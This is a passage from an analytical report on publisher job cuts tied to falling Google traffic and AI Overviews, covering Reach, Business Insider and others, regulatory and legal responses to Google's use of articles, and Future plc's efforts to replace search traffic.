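In May the board said it would concentrate on reducing debt in the second half of the year. Future still spent another £16m on buybacks between April and September, bringing the year's total to £53.2m. It has since paused them, no more than two months after telling staff at Android Central, Tom's Guide and TechRadar that their jobs were at risk.

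## Job cuts at other publishers that lost Google traffic

Future was one of many publishers to lose visits from Google. Reach, Britain's largest commercial news publisher, got 55% fewer visits from Google in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. In September it announced plans to cut about 220 editorial jobs. Business Insider, an American business news site, announced in December that it was cutting about a quarter of its staff. Neither company shares an owner, managers or software with Future, so mistakes at Future alone are unlikely to have caused Future's loss of traffic. But AI Overviews explain only part of what happened at Reach and Business Insider, as at Future.

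### Reach

Reach owns the *Mirror*, the *Express*, the *Daily Star* and about 100 local titles. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Reach to cut editorial team by further 160 jobs* that it would cut 220 roles, create 60 new ones and close three local websites: Kent Live, Aberdeen Live and Galway Beo. A year earlier, Reach had told more than 600 journalists that their jobs were at risk. Tobitt (2025) reported in *Reach to cut editorial headcount by 186 in ‘biggest reorganisation’ yet* that it planned 321 redundancies and 135 new roles, though the final reduction was apparently smaller.

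David Higgerson, Reach's chief content officer, told staff in September 2026 that there was a "mammoth shift in how audiences want content and journalism". He said Reach would publish fewer stories and put more effort into original ones. He chose the three websites because Reach wasn't the leading publisher in those areas, though it is in almost every other local market. In the quoted parts of his memo, he mentioned falling page views but not Google or AI.

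The press has reported falls of 46% and 55% in Reach's Google traffic. The 46% figure covers only Google Discover, in the second half of 2025. Tobitt's *Plunging Google Discover traffic hits Reach digital revenue* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Piers North, as saying that traffic from Google Search was "relatively stable" in that period, though "still a little bit under pressure". He blamed the Discover losses on Google's preference for video and posts by ordinary users. Reach's traffic problems therefore began mainly in Discover, when Google was already showing AI Overviews above many search results.

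Tobitt (2026) reported in *Reach moves away from 'volume' as traffic, revenue and share price plunge* that total visits from Google fell 55% in the first half of 2026. Overviews may have done more damage by then, but the figure can't show how much because it combines visits from Search and Discover.

Reach's page views rose by 6% in the first half of 2025, then fell by 8% in the second half and by 40% in the first half of 2026. Future's sessions also started to fall quickly in 2025. The two publishers cover such different subjects that they probably wouldn't have started losing visits within months of each other without a change at Google.

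Google doesn't seem to account for the whole 40% fall in Reach's page views. In March 2026 it supplied about 35% of them. If that share held throughout the first half of 2026, then for every 100 page views Reach had a year earlier, it now had 60, of which 21 came from Google. Before a 55% fall, Google would have supplied about 47 (21 ÷ 0.45), so Reach would have lost about 26 page views from Google and 14 from elsewhere. New paywalls or having fewer journalists may explain some of the 14. Reach's average number of employees fell by 15% over the year, from 3,555 to 3,023, although that includes printing plant workers.

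### Why Reach's profit held up

Reach's revenue fell by £23.1m in the half-year, to £232.9m. Print accounted for about £16m of the fall and digital for £7m, based on figures in PPC Land's *Reach halves dividend to 1.44p as Google referrals cut 55% of traffic* (2026). Programmatic advertising on Reach's own websites makes up about a third of its digital revenue, or 8% of its total revenue. The share of Future's revenue that depends directly on website visits is twice as large, at 16%.

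Reach also reported that revenue per thousand page views had risen by 49%. PPC Land suggests that Reach may be earning more from each remaining advertising space. That may be partly true, but Reach seems to have divided all its digital revenue, including what it earns on social media, by the page views on its websites:

$$\frac{1 - 0.114}{1 - 0.40} \approx 1.48$$

Reach's digital revenue fell by 11.4% and its page views by 40%, so revenue per page view rose by about 48%, almost exactly the reported rise. This measure would rise even if advertising prices stayed the same, as long as page views fell faster than income from Facebook and YouTube. Reach's revenue from outside its own websites grew by more than 90%.

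Reach's adjusted operating profit fell by only £1.8m, to £43.0m, because it cut costs by 10.3%. North said in a statement, reprinted in InPublishing's *Reach announces half year results* (2026), that Reach was still on track to meet market expectations. Future had cut its own profit forecast in March.

Reach therefore kept its profit steady by cutting jobs, rather than cutting them after its profit had collapsed. Unlike Future, it must also make large payments into its pension schemes, of £57m in both 2026 and 2027, before they drop to about £15m in 2028. At the first half's rate, £57m is more than half of Reach's annual operating cash flow. Reach would probably have cut some jobs even if its Google traffic had held steady, because newspaper sales were falling and the pension payments were due.

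The loss of Google traffic helps explain which jobs Reach cut. North told Press Gazette that the volume of articles "obviously was there to attract the referrals". Reach used to give reporters page view targets and urge them to file several stories a day. If Google sends fewer readers, many of those stories no longer earn enough to justify writing them. Reach wants its main measure of success to be "active engaged time", the time people spend reading or watching, by the end of 2026.

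The National Union of Journalists asked Reach to reconsider closing GalwayBeo and making about a dozen redundancies across Ireland. The Irish Times' *Reach's decision to close GalwayBeo and cut jobs an 'act of self-sabotage'* (2026) takes its headline from the union's response. Cutting journalists can lose a publisher more readers. Tobitt notes, though, that several publishers, including *The Times* and Hearst UK, have deliberately published less, and that page views have often grown. But publishing fewer articles with the same staff is different from doing so with 160 fewer people.

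Reach's plan relies heavily on digital subscriptions. It had 40,000 subscribers in July and wants 75,000 by the end of the year, at prices between £1.99 and £6.99 a month. Even if all 75,000 paid the top price, they would bring in £6.3m a year, less than the digital revenue Reach lost in six months.

### Business Insider

Business Insider's cuts on 2 December were its third round of the year. Katz (2026), in *Business Insider Hit With 3rd Round of Layoffs This Year*, reported that the newsroom lost a smaller share of its jobs than other departments, but the company wouldn't give numbers for each department. Ten people had lost their jobs in May 2026, and the company had cut 21% of its staff in May 2025. Ignoring smaller rounds and new hires, the 21% cut and December's 25% cut together removed about 41% of the workforce (1 − 0.79 × 0.75).

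*Business Insider layoffs* (Roush, 2026) published the memos to staff. The chief executive, Christian Baesler, wrote that visits from search engines and social media had become less dependable, and that AI was answering a growing number of questions itself. *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff* (Stanciuc, 2026), which reported the cuts the next day, attributed the falling traffic to AI answers. Baesler's explanation was broader, since Facebook can send fewer readers to news sites for reasons unrelated to AI, and the AI he meant could be ChatGPT as well as Google's.

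His memo gives no figure for the lost traffic. The best-known estimate comes from Similarweb, which estimates website traffic from outside. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that, by this estimate, visits to Business Insider from search had fallen by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. AI Overviews launched in the US in May 2024, about two years into that period, so they may have worsened the decline but can't have started it.

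The May 2025 cuts are particularly relevant to Future because Business Insider largely gave up on the sort of buying guide that TechRadar and Tom's Guide still publish. Barbara Peng, then chief executive, said that 70% of the business was sensitive to traffic to some degree. She closed most of the commerce operation, which earned affiliate income from product recommendations, because it relied on search. Business Insider made a deeper cut 18 months later, so cutting back the part of the business most exposed to Google didn't solve its problems.

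Baesler may have wanted to reorganise the company anyway, since he had joined only in June and new chief executives often restructure. *Business Insider's Great Contraction* (Korach, 2026) describes his plan to divide the newsroom into "reach" and "depth" teams. The reach team will write for large audiences and steer some of those readers towards a subscription. The depth team will run specialist "franchises", such as Hedge Fund Insider, built around well-known reporters, with newsletters, podcasts and events. The company plans to launch a more expensive subscription in early 2027 and to give the leading journalists a share of their franchises' earnings.

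*Business Insider to cut nearly half of staff in Singapore* (Lim, 2026) reported that nearly half of the nine-person bureau was expected to go. The bureau's chief, Meghan Morris, said those leaving included people who had won awards and driven traffic. If she is right, bringing in traffic is no longer enough to protect a journalist's job at Business Insider.

### When AI does the work

Reach and Business Insider lost readers, some of them probably to AI. AI can also remove jobs by doing the work itself, whether or not the publisher has lost any readers. A simple formula separates the two:

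$$J = \frac{Q}{k}$$

*J* is the number of jobs, *Q* the amount of work the publisher wants and *k* the amount each employee can do. When a site loses readers, fewer articles are worth writing and *Q* falls. When software takes over some of the work, *k* rises. Both can happen at the same company. If *Q* falls by 20% and *k* rises by 25%, *J* falls by 36%.

Brooker (2026), in *Telegraph cuts up to 100 jobs*, reported in October that the newspaper wanted to become a "global, AI-powered" business. It told staff that it would use AI to "reinvent the reader experience" and that it needed "clearer accountability, faster decision-making". In the quoted passages, the Telegraph doesn't blame lost traffic for the cuts or say that software will do the work of the people who leave.

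The change of owner is a more ordinary explanation for at least some of those cuts. Axel Springer, the German group that also owns Business Insider, had completed its takeover of the Telegraph less than four months earlier, and new owners often cut jobs. The Telegraph had also spent three years waiting for a buyer, with little freedom to invest. "AI-powered" describes the company Axel Springer wants to build, and it's unclear how many of the 100 jobs depend on AI.

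GB News, a British television channel, is a clearer example. It proposed in July to cut up to 90 jobs, about a third of its workforce, and believes it needs fewer people because it has automated some of its work. *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked* (Tobitt, 2026) also reports that Scripps, an American broadcaster, had cut 432 jobs by August. Its chief executive attributed the cuts to AI, automation and moving some roles to central teams. Scripps is introducing news programmes without a presenter in about a dozen of its local markets, with AI helping to link the recorded reports.

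Neither broadcaster relies much on visits from Google, so lost search traffic is unlikely to have caused the job cuts. Automation may not be the only reason for them, because GB News lost £22m in the year to May 2025 and had to save money.

A publisher's output after job cuts can help show whether it cut jobs because it lost readers or because it automated work. Reach plans to publish fewer stories, as a company would if it had lost the readers for them. GB News says its programmes won't change, which is what automation should make possible. Future has both lost search traffic and given ChatGPT to all its staff. If TechRadar and Tom's Guide publish far fewer articles after October, lost readers are the more likely cause of the cuts. If they publish just as many, either software or the remaining staff must be doing more of the work.

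### Cuts with other causes

Press Gazette counted about 6,000 journalism job cuts in the UK and US in 2023, at least 3,875 in 2024 and at least 3,434 in 2025. The total fell while Google was showing AI Overviews on more searches, though it might have fallen further without them. Publishers made the most cuts in 2023, the year before Overviews launched, so journalism was also losing jobs for other reasons.

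Publishers are still cutting jobs for reasons other than AI Overviews. The BBC, which doesn't depend on advertising in Britain, plans to cut up to 2,000 jobs to help save £500m. Pink News, an LGBTQ+ publisher, proposed up to 11 redundancies in August because Snapchat, where it makes most of its revenue, was retiring the format it used. Like Future, Pink News lost income because a technology company it depended on changed how it distributes articles.

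A company's workforce can also shrink by less than the number of people it lays off, because it may be hiring too. People Inc, a large American magazine publisher, laid off 369 people in two rounds in 2025, according to Press Gazette's *Journalism job cuts 2025 tracked*. When the company announced the second round, its chief executive said it had hired 320 people over the previous year.

When USA Today Co told staff about job cuts in September 2026, it said that "search traffic is under pressure" and that producing more articles was less effective at increasing its audience than it used to be. It didn't say how many jobs it was cutting. IGN, which competes with Future's GamesRadar+, also made layoffs that month, and its head of technology coverage was among those who left. The union's statement referred only to "the challenges the media industry is facing", so the IGN layoffs are not evidence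 about Google either way.

### Publishers that grew anyway

Visits to *Newsweek*'s website fell by about 75% in a year, yet in July 2026 its chief executive expected annual revenue to pass $100m for the first time. The growth came from company rankings, video and a healthcare advertising business that it had bought the year before. *Newsweek* still laid off staff in its rankings and video teams.

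Subscriptions offer better protection because subscribers pay the same however many articles they read, and usually go straight to the website or app. The *Financial Times* has charged for its website since 2002 and passed a million digital subscribers in 2022. It built that readership before AI Overviews existed, when new readers could still find its journalism quite easily through Google. Its success is good evidence that an established subscription business can do without much search traffic, but much weaker evidence that a publisher can build one now.

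More recently, Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, was cutting jobs even though it was growing and had many subscribers. In June 2026 a union representing its staff complained that the company was planning to cut at least 28 jobs just after the chief executive had boasted of large rises in revenue and profit. The union had a reason to stress the good results. Dow Jones also sells data to businesses, so newspaper subscriptions may not explain all of the growth.

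Investors seem to value subscribers highly. Axel Springer agreed to pay £575m for the Telegraph, and Digiday's *Media Briefing* describes the deal as partly a bet on the Telegraph's subscriber base. Reach's total market value was £144m in July, though its pension payments lower that figure.

TechRadar would find it difficult to copy the *Financial Times*'s subscription model. Many of that newspaper's readers use it every day for work, and some have employers who pay for it. Somebody who buys a laptop every four years has little reason to pay each month for laptop reviews.

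The table compares the main cases, with Future's for reference.

| Publisher | Jobs cut | Stated cause | Measured traffic loss | Reliance on search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future, January and October 2026 | 45 in January (30 net); October total unknown | Changes in how readers find articles; then the decline in search | Sessions down 15% in the half-year to March 2026 | 16% of revenue depends directly on website visits |
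| Reach, September 2026 | About 220 (160 net) | Move from volume to original journalism | Visits from Google down 55% and page views down 40% in the first half of 2026 | Google supplied about 35% of page views |
| Business Insider, December 2026 | About 25% of staff | Less reliable search and social traffic; AI answers | Search visits down 55% from April 2022 to April 2025 | 70% of the business sensitive to traffic in 2025 |
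| The Telegraph, October 2026 | Up to 100 | Simpler organisation; "AI-powered" ambition | No figure given | Probably lower, because of its subscribers |
| GB News, July 2026 | Up to 90 | Automated work | No figure given | Low, as it is mainly a television channel |

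## Whether publishers can keep their work out of AI Overviews

Google now has to let publishers keep their articles out of AI Overviews without removing them from its ordinary results, at least for searches made in the UK. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered this in June 2026, and most of the order took effect on 3 December. The order will probably do little for TechRadar's traffic, because Google can still write an Overview from other sites' reviews.

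### The technical controls

Google uses articles for AI in two main ways, training and grounding. Training adjusts a model on a large collection of text before anybody asks it a question. Grounding means finding relevant pages when somebody searches and having the model base its answer on them. Google grounds Overviews in its search results, so a publisher that opts out only of training can still find its reviews summarised in an Overview.

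| Control | What it stops | What it leaves running | Cost in ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot, Google's main crawler | Google reading the site, for links or for AI | Overviews based on other sites | Nearly all visits from Search |
| Google-Extended | Training of Gemini models, and grounding outside Search | Overviews and AI Mode | None |
| Snippet limits | Google quoting the text in results or using it in Overviews | The ordinary link | A shorter description or none, so probably fewer clicks |
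| Search Console control | Links and grounding in Overviews, AI Mode and Discover's AI summaries | The ordinary link | No ranking penalty, according to Google |

A publisher can block Googlebot, Google's crawler, in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers may not fetch. Googlebot collects pages for ordinary results and Overviews in the same visit, so blocking it gives up both. A laptop guide might still appear as a link without a description if other sites linked to it, but Google couldn't read it and would have little reason to rank it.

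Google-Extended is a name that a site can list in robots.txt to keep its pages out of Gemini's training. It has no crawler of its own, so Googlebot still copies the pages. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* lists it alongside the snippet controls, which, unlike Google-Extended, apply to Overviews. According to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the final decision on the British rules, Google has since told the regulator that it could also keep such pages out of fine-tuning, a later round of training for a particular job, for the models that write AI answers in Search, though this still doesn't cover grounding.

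A snippet is the short extract below a link in search results. Publishers can remove it with a `nosnippet` tag, shorten it with `max-snippet`, or use `data-nosnippet` to stop Google from quoting a particular passage. Tom's Guide could block the paragraph that names its best laptop and leave the introduction available. But this would also remove the paragraph from ordinary snippets, where it may persuade people to click, and an Overview could still name the same laptop if another site had recommended it.

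The newest control is a switch in Search Console, which Google began testing in June 2026. According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, a site that opts out gets no visits or impressions from AI features, and Google doesn't use the choice in ranking. MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* reported that only selected website owners had the switch at first. *Search generative AI controls rolling out beyond the UK*, by the marketing agency Herdl, says that some US site owners have since seen it.

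News sites that opt out of AI Overviews may lose Top Stories placements as well as links in the summary. Google sometimes places Top Stories, its row of news articles, inside an Overview. Search Engine Journal's *What opting out of Google's AI search features means now* quotes Shehata of NewzDash, who expects that sites using the opt-out switch will probably disappear from that row. Google hasn't confirmed this.

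### Why withdrawing alone rarely helps

Suppose again that a site's first-ranked article gets 23 clicks per hundred searches without an Overview and 15 with one, three of them from a link inside it. If the site withdraws and Google writes the Overview from rivals' pages, the site's clicks fall from 15 to 12. If its withdrawal means that Google shows no Overview, they rise to 23. Withdrawing therefore pays only if

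$$12 + 11p > 15, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{3}{11} \approx 27\%$$

where *p* is the probability that Google drops the Overview because the site has withdrawn.

For "best laptop", *p* is close to zero, because dozens of other buying guides and many forum posts can supply an answer. It would be higher for a review of a phone that nobody else has tested, but only until other sites test it or repeat the findings.

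If every site withdrew, the one in first place would get its 23 clicks back. But sites lower down would have a reason to return. A site that ranks tenth gets hardly any clicks from its ordinary link, so it would lose few to an Overview and could gain some from a link inside it. Publishers couldn't easily solve this by agreeing to withdraw together, because an agreement between competitors to withhold supply may break competition law.

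Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won’t Help* also concludes that a publisher that opts out on its own doesn't regain its traffic, because Google still shows Overviews. I think this is right for most of what a technology site publishes.

### The British requirement

On 10 October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search. This status allows the CMA to set rules for Google without first proving that it broke the law. The CMA's *Google's general search and search advertising services* shows that consultation on the rules opened on 28 January 2026. The CMA imposed the publisher requirement, its first under the new system, on 3 June.

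Google must let publishers withhold their articles from training and grounding, inside and outside Search. It may not punish publishers that do so by ranking their ordinary links lower or displaying those links differently. It must also take reasonable steps to credit articles clearly and accurately in AI answers.

Google also has to give publishers their impressions, clicks and click rate in AI features, and indicate which visits came from those features. Future could then compare the commission it earns from a visit through an Overview with the commission from an ordinary search visit. However, Google may combine the figures for Overviews and AI Mode, so a publisher may not know which one a reader used.

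*The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), the CMA's summary for publishers, gives Google until 3 December 2026 to comply with most of the requirement. A control for individual pages is due in early March 2027. Google announced its first reports on AI impressions on 3 June, the day of the decision. It isn't yet clear whether Google met the December deadline in full. Google must report to the CMA every six months for the first year, including on how many publishers use each control.

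The rules apply to what people in the UK see, wherever the publisher is based. Future would therefore not have the same controls in the US, its larger advertising market, unless Google offers them there too. The CMA also added a provision to stop Google retaliating in other countries against publishers that opt out in the UK.

Even with these controls, Google doesn't have to remove articles from models it has already trained, and it is allowed to use open-source datasets that contain articles a publisher has withheld. But it can't get around an opt-out by, for example, paying another company to crawl the site.

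Publishers' biggest unmet request was a separate crawler for AI. A site could then block the AI crawler, allow the search crawler and see in its own records which pages each had visited. The CMA thought this would be about as effective as better controls but cost more. Publishers replied that Google already runs several crawlers. The CMA answered that the others are far smaller. Googlebot did about half of all web crawling in May 2025, while Google's image crawler did only 3.3%. A separate crawler also wouldn't show what Google did with a page after collecting it, so somebody would still have to check.

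The regulator also left payment for later, saying it would "bring forward work on further measures" if publishers needed them to get a fair exchange of value. Its other current work on Search includes a proposal on user choice. *Google's general search services* (CMA, 2026) shows that the regulator was still analysing the responses in late October.

### Google's objections

Google told the CMA that Search is an integrated product in which Overviews and AI Mode increasingly work as one. Publishers wanted a separate switch for each, so that they could leave AI Mode even if they felt unable to leave Overviews, which appear at the top of ordinary results. The CMA sided with Google on this point, mainly because more switches would make the controls harder to use.

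Google was less successful in opposing controls for individual pages. It said the controls would require it to crawl pages repeatedly, at a cost to publishers as well as itself, and would give users inconsistent results. Publishers answered that Google already obeys tags on individual pages for other purposes. The CMA saw no evidence that the controls would require more crawling, and Google later confirmed that it could introduce them given nine months.

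Page-level control matters to a site like Tom's Guide, which might want to keep its laptop tests out of AI Overviews but leave its how-to articles in. With only a site-wide switch, it has to make the same choice for both.

Google also argued that letting publishers refuse training but accept grounding would allow free-riding, because they would get visits from AI answers without contributing to the model that produces them. Publishers said the two uses have different purposes and that they should be able to bargain over each. The CMA didn't require separate controls for training and grounding because it had seen no evidence that publishers needed them to make meaningful choices.

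Another complaint was that Google would face heavier restrictions than its close rivals in AI. This is true, but the requirement addresses publishers' dependence on Google Search, which no other AI company can exploit to the same extent. A publisher can block OpenAI's crawlers without losing any visits from Google Search, but before the new switch, it couldn't stop Google from using its work to ground AI Overviews without also giving up at least its snippets in ordinary results.

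The argument that Overviews benefit users is harder to assess. In Agarwal and Sen's two-week experiment, people who couldn't see Overviews were just as satisfied with Google as those who could, though many people presumably like getting an answer without opening several websites.

### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened a formal investigation into Google in December 2025. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025), the investigation mainly concerns whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and whether it gives itself privileged access to their articles, which would put rival AI developers at a disadvantage.

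The case is still at the evidence stage. In the summer the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's opt-out, with replies due by 28 August. Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, suggests the answers may determine whether the Commission accepts the opt-out as enough. The Commission doesn't appear to have issued a statement of objections, which would set out formal charges.

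Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July 2026, nearly two years after the UK. In August a French press association asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for using articles in them, according to *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the groups gave the Commission more evidence, drawn from the French launch, in late October.

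The French figures could be unusually informative because Overviews arrived there all at once, after Google spent two years developing them elsewhere. Publishers would still need to show that visits fell more in France than in countries where nothing had changed.

The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its global revenue and order it to change its behaviour. Creatives Unite's *Commission to investigate Google's AI practices* says the investigation has no legal deadline, so a decision may come too late to affect Future's current cuts. The European Publishers Council, a trade body, wants publishers to be paid for the use of their work and to have the right to refuse it. An order that included payment would go further than the British requirement.

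### The American lawsuits

American publishers have had less success. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, *Billboard* and *Variety*, sued Google in September 2025, after the education company Chegg brought a similar case. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both on 30 September 2026. *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate".

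Mehta, who had ruled in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, seemed sympathetic at the hearing. Jason Kint, who heads a publishers' trade body, reported him saying that the situation "all seems really unfair" and that Google had built its improvement "on the backs of the publishers". Kint had an interest in the outcome, but *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims* (Montti, 2026) also reports that Mehta recognised the harm and found that federal law didn't cover it.

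The claims failed for different reasons, which 久遠 (2026), in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*, summarises for Japanese readers:

- **Reciprocal dealing.** The companies said Google would send them search visits only if they supplied articles for its AI. Mehta found no agreement to that effect. Rao (2026), in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*, quotes him as describing an "expectation" instead.
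- **Tying.** This means forcing customers who want one product to take another. The companies hadn't shown that Overviews were a separate product from Search.
- **Attempted monopolisation.** They had defined too vaguely the market that Google was supposedly trying to take over.

Google had argued that Overviews were a lawful improvement to Search. It also said that users could still click through to publishers' sites and that it had no duty to provide visits on publishers' terms, according to Storyboard18's *Google seeks dismissal of Rolling Stone's publisher lawsuit over AI summaries* (2026). Publishers replied that they had let Google copy their articles in return for visits, and Google now used the same copies to keep readers on its own page. According to Kint, Google's lawyers called that bargain a "vague historical course of dealing".

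Google can consistently call Overviews inseparable from Search while offering a switch that lets publishers keep their articles out of Overviews but in Search. American courts usually decide whether two products are separate by asking whether customers would want them separately, and few people look for an AI Overview without a search engine. The CMA was concerned with a different question, whether a publisher's articles can appear in Search without appearing in Overviews.

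A federal judge had already dismissed another case in March. The publisher of the *Helena World*, an Arkansas newspaper, and Emmerich Newspapers of Mississippi had sued on behalf of online news publishers across the country. *US judge dismisses Google monopoly claim brought by local publishers* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that they couldn't prove harm. *Judge Dismisses Publishers’ AI Antitrust Tying Claims Against Google* (Mealey's, 2026) adds that these publishers, too, had failed to show that Search and Overviews were separate products.

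No appeal by Penske or Chegg seems to have been reported. Mehta didn't examine their state-law claims, so they may be able to bring those claims again in state courts. The government's monopoly case against Google continues, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. That case is mainly about how Google kept its position in search, including by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Even a clear win for the government wouldn't necessarily change how Google uses publishers' articles.

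### What a review site could get back

Of the three possible benefits, publishers have won only control over whether their work appears in AI Overviews. That control is useful when a summary misstates a review or when a publisher has something Google can't find elsewhere. With an ordinary buying guide, a publisher usually loses visits whether or not it opts out, and the difference is slight.

Payment could be worth much more, but the right amount depends on the article. The invented laptop guide earned £18,600 from 100,000 visits, or 18.6p a visit. If an Overview costs it eight visits per hundred searches, as in the first-ranked article example, Google would have to pay about £1.49 per hundred searches to replace the lost income. A how-to article that earned only 3.6p a visit, all from advertising, would need about 29p. A flat fee per article, or a scheme designed around newspapers, could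 therefore leave a review site badly underpaid.

A legal right to payment may also be worth little without bargaining power. EU law already gives press publishers the right to refuse some online uses of their work or charge for them. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen told the CMA that publishers' weak position against Google had undermined this right, and argued for mandatory licensing instead. The CMA expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers' position because they can now withhold their work. That should help a publisher with exclusive test results more than one whose recommendations match other publishers'.

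Visits are the hardest to restore. Google would have to show fewer Overviews or give readers more reason to click through from them. None of the decisions so far requires it to show fewer. Better credit for sources might bring a few more clicks. None of these remedies would reverse an algorithm update or bring back the visits Future lost when Google Discover started favouring YouTube and X.

Future isn't among the publishers the CMA names in its decision, though some responses were anonymous. The Professional Publishers Association, which represents magazine and specialist publishers, argued for separate crawlers and for separate controls over Overviews and AI Mode, but still welcomed the final decision. Li Ying has described TechRadar's high ranking among ChatGPT's sources as an opportunity, so Future seems unlikely to withdraw all its sites from Google's AI answers.

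Future could still test the effect of withdrawing some pages. Once the page-level control arrives in March, it could withhold a random half of its buying guides from AI Overviews and compare their visits and commission from British readers with those of the other half. After a few months it would know what a place in an Overview is worth to TechRadar, and it could use that figure in any negotiation with Google.

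## What Future is doing to replace search traffic

Under its Google-Zero strategy, Future is trying to reach readers through memberships, newsletters, social media, Apple News and chatbots, and to sell advertisers services that don't depend on page views. At the start of its financial year in October 2025, Future announced plans for eleven new products, and it had launched eight by May 2026. So far they have replaced only a small part of the lost income.

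The decline Future has to make up for began before Google launched AI Overviews. McFerran (2026) reports in *Future Publishing Says EDGE And Retro Gamer Magazines Are 'Brands In Transition'* that Future's web traffic has halved since 2022. If sessions had fallen to about 250 million a month by September 2026, they would have been about 500 million a month in 2022. On that assumption, more than half of the fall came before Overviews launched, since Future averaged about 340 million a month in the half-year to March 2024.

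### Future+, Collab, Helix and Signal

The table lists five of the products as they stood in May 2026. Renewal belongs to Go.Compare, and the other four belong to the consumer publishing business.

| Product | What it is | How it should earn money | Progress by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future+ | Website membership with extra tools and features | Better data on readers, which advertisers pay for | 200,000 members on seven brands |
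| Collab | A network of outside creators who publish through Future | Direct advertising, sponsored posts and commission | Over 2 million page views in six months |
| Helix | Data on readers' behaviour, for choosing who sees an advertisement | Targeted advertising campaigns | Click rate 21% higher than on other advertisements |
| Signal | Shopping tools for websites, social media, Go.Compare and chatbots | Affiliate commission | A product search tool on Tom's Guide; first ChatGPT app nearly ready |
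| Renewal | An app that holds a customer's insurance policies | Less spending to win the same customer again | Launched in February |

Future says its Future+ members are valuable because they are more engaged and supply more data. It doesn't mention fees, so joining is presumably free. Future can send articles directly to readers who sign up instead of waiting for them to search. But 200,000 people who each visit ten times a month produce only 2 million sessions. Future lost 50 million sessions a month in the year to March 2026, and replacing them all at that rate would take 5 million members.

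Collab is smaller still. At the rates in the hypothetical laptop guide example (six advertisements a page, each earning £4 per thousand views), 2 million page views would earn £48,000. Collab will matter to a company of Future's size only if brands pay a lot more for creators' sponsored posts.

Helix's 21% is a relative increase, so an advertisement that would normally get 100 clicks gets 121. The advertiser's sales won't necessarily rise by 21%, because Helix picks people who have already shown an interest in, say, laptops, and some of them would have bought one anyway. Future launched Helix in March and published the figure in mid-May, so it covers less than three months. Helix also relies on data about what people do on Future's sites, which fewer people are visiting.

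Signal is the closest replacement for the buying guide. Its Product Finder tool on Tom's Guide uses AI to help readers find a product once they are on the site. Each remaining session would have to earn 18% more commission to make up for a 15% fall in sessions. In the half-year to March, each session earned about 11% less, though much of Signal was too new to have made a difference.

The other part of Signal puts Future's recommendations where people now shop. In May, Future was about to submit a ChatGPT app for its fashion site Who What Wear. A user could ask ChatGPT for a winter coat, see coats the site recommends and buy one, and Future could earn commission without the user visiting its website. The risk is that OpenAI decides which apps ChatGPT offers, much as Google decides what to show above the links in its search results.

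Customers who renew through the app could also reduce what Future pays Google. In the earlier example, Go.Compare earned £50 from a policy and spent £20 on search advertisements to find the customer. If the customer comes back through the app the following year, Go.Compare keeps nearly all of the £50. Future hasn't said how many people use the app, and in May it was still trying to increase the number.

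### Why Future bought SheerLuxe

SheerLuxe already reaches readers mainly through newsletters and social media, as Future wants its other brands to do. Future calls it a "Google zero" brand. According to City AM's *Future bets on SheerLuxe as Google squeezes digital publishers*, SheerLuxe had revenue of £12.6m in the year to September 2025 and margins of about 40%, which implies a profit of about £5m.

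Future paid £39.9m for SheerLuxe at first, and Business Quarter puts the total at £50.2m, including later payments that depend on SheerLuxe's EBITDA continuing to grow by at least 10% a year. That is eight to ten times SheerLuxe's annual profit. In May, investors valued the whole of Future, including its debt, at only a little over three times its expected EBITDA. Future presumably paid a higher multiple for SheerLuxe because it was growing and didn't need Google.

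SheerLuxe's annual revenue is about the same as the £12.2m of affiliate income that Future lost in one half-year. To justify the price, SheerLuxe probably has to grow quickly or help other brands copy its methods. TechRadar could make more videos with recognisable presenters, but it would be competing with independent reviewers who already do this on YouTube.

Relying on social media also leaves Future exposed to other companies' decisions, as Pink News found when Snapchat retired the format it used. Newsletters are safer because the publisher has the readers' email addresses.

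### What Future Optic sells

Of the new products for which Future has published a figure, Future Optic has brought in the most income so far. Future calls it an "AI visibility ad package". When somebody asks ChatGPT which phone has the best camera, it may search the web and write an answer that names a few phones and links to the reviews it used. Phone makers want to be in that answer, and Future offers to help because its pages are often among the sources. Its clients include Samsung, according to MarketBeat (2025).

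Future's description of Optic as "tailored generative AI optimisation services" suggests that clients get both advice and advertising. Samsung might learn which questions lead chatbots to recommend a competitor and which pages the chatbots cite. Future could then publish sponsored articles that answer those questions with facts about Samsung's phones, laid out so that a chatbot can easily find and quote them.

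TechRadar can't properly sell good reviews to Optic's clients, because it would lose the independence that makes its reviews worth citing. Sponsored articles avoid this problem on the website, where British advertising rules require them to be labelled. But a chatbot may repeat a claim from a sponsored article without the label, and its user would mistake an advertisement for a reviewer's opinion. AI companies have good reason to prevent this. Google already penalises any site that publishes other companies' material to exploit the site's own search ranking, and a similar rule for AI answers could make Optic much less useful.

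In May 2026 Future said it had "£2m sold to date and £10m booked for the full year". It doesn't define either term, and the figures are confusing because a company usually sells something no later than it books the order. Future probably meant that clients had signed contracts worth £10m for the year to September 2026, and that it had delivered £2m of the work. This fits its statement on the same day that Optic was contributing to its profit and loss account, because a company normally records advertising revenue as it delivers the campaign.

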